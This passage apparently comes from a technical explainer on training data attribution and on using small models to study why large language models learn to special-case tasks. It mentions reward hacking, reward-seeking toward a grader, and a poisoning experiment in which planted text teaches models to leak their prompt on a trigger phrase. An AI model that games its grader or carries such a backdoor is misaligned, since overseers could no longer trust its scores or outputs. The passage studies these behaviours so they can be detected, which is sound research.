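The best-known approximation is the influence function. Suppose a model is a single number w, and training picks the value with the lowest average squared distance from the targets 2, 3 and 7. The best value is their mean, 4. Without the 7 it would be 2.5, a change of −1.5. The influence function starts from the slope of the loss on the 7 at w = 4, which is 2(4 − 7) = −6. It divides this by the curvature of the average loss, 2, and by the number of examples, 3, to get an estimated change of −1. This estimate is rough, but the error becomes small when there are many examples.

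The calculation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is typically true of language models. Unrolled differentiation avoids both assumptions by following the steps of the actual run and calculating how giving one example slightly less weight would have changed every later step. It tends to be more accurate but takes more computation.

Training amplifies small differences, so leaving out one early example can also change the model in ways unrelated to what the model would have learned from it. This is a problem for both methods. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define an example's influence as how much removing it changes the distribution of results across possible runs.

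The average of that distribution can hide a large effect. Suppose that with a certain training example, every seed produces a model that special-cases on half of its tasks. Without the example, half of the seeds produce models that always special-case and half produce models that never do. The average rate is 50% either way, so an attribution method based on averages would assign the example no influence, even though removing it changes every model's rate by 50 percentage points.

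Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one example moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

Researchers can estimate how a training example's influence is distributed across runs by training several models and applying unrolled differentiation to each. A developer with one large run has only one sample from that distribution. If the calculation ranks one forum post as the biggest contributor to special-casing, the same calculation on a run with another seed might rank a different post first.

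Finding the examples that raised a property also doesn't show that training selected for it. In the earlier experiment, a model hacked more after training only on honest solutions. A perfect attribution method would trace the increase to those solutions, but training had not rewarded hacking on any of them. The developer also has to check whether the property improved the model's score on the examples that strengthened it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train it on next.

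### Small models as stand-ins

A developer who can't repeat a large run may still be able to train dozens of small models with a similar recipe. How much these reveal about the large model depends on the property. Lesci and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They could use a model with 410 million weights to predict which batches the largest one memorized and for how long. The two smallest models were less predictive, possibly because their training was unstable. Larger models also memorized more, and the smallest showed no lasting memorization, so the small models predicted the pattern of memorization better than the amount.

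Some effects don't appear in small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their experiments with models of several sizes. Even a model with 179 million weights learned from planted text to leak its prompt in response to a trigger phrase. But adding math problems to the training data produced reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million weights. Someone who used only the smallest model would have concluded that the math problems had no effect.

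A developer studying special-casing should therefore train small models of several sizes. Suppose there are 20 seeds at each of three sizes. If 18, 17 and 19 of them special-case, and the large model does too, its special-casing is probably not an accident of its seed, unless something changes at larger sizes. If the counts are 2, 9 and 17, special-casing is becoming more common with size. That trend could still reverse, because larger models may be better at finding the hack, while still larger ones may solve the tasks honestly and gain nothing from it. If no small model special-cases, the result is weak evidence about the large one, because the small models may never have produced the hack during training.

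This last problem is most serious when the property is a motive. A model can't aim to please a grader unless it has some idea that there is one, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more likely as models understand their situation better. Fifty small models that never seek reward would therefore be weak evidence that a frontier model won't.

Small models are most useful when they yield a prediction that the developer can check on the large one. Suppose that, in small models of every size, special-casing fades within 500 steps when the reward for it is removed early in reinforcement learning. The developer can then restart the large model twice from an early checkpoint, once in the severed condition and once with the reward unchanged. Running each branch for 500 steps would be enough for a first check.
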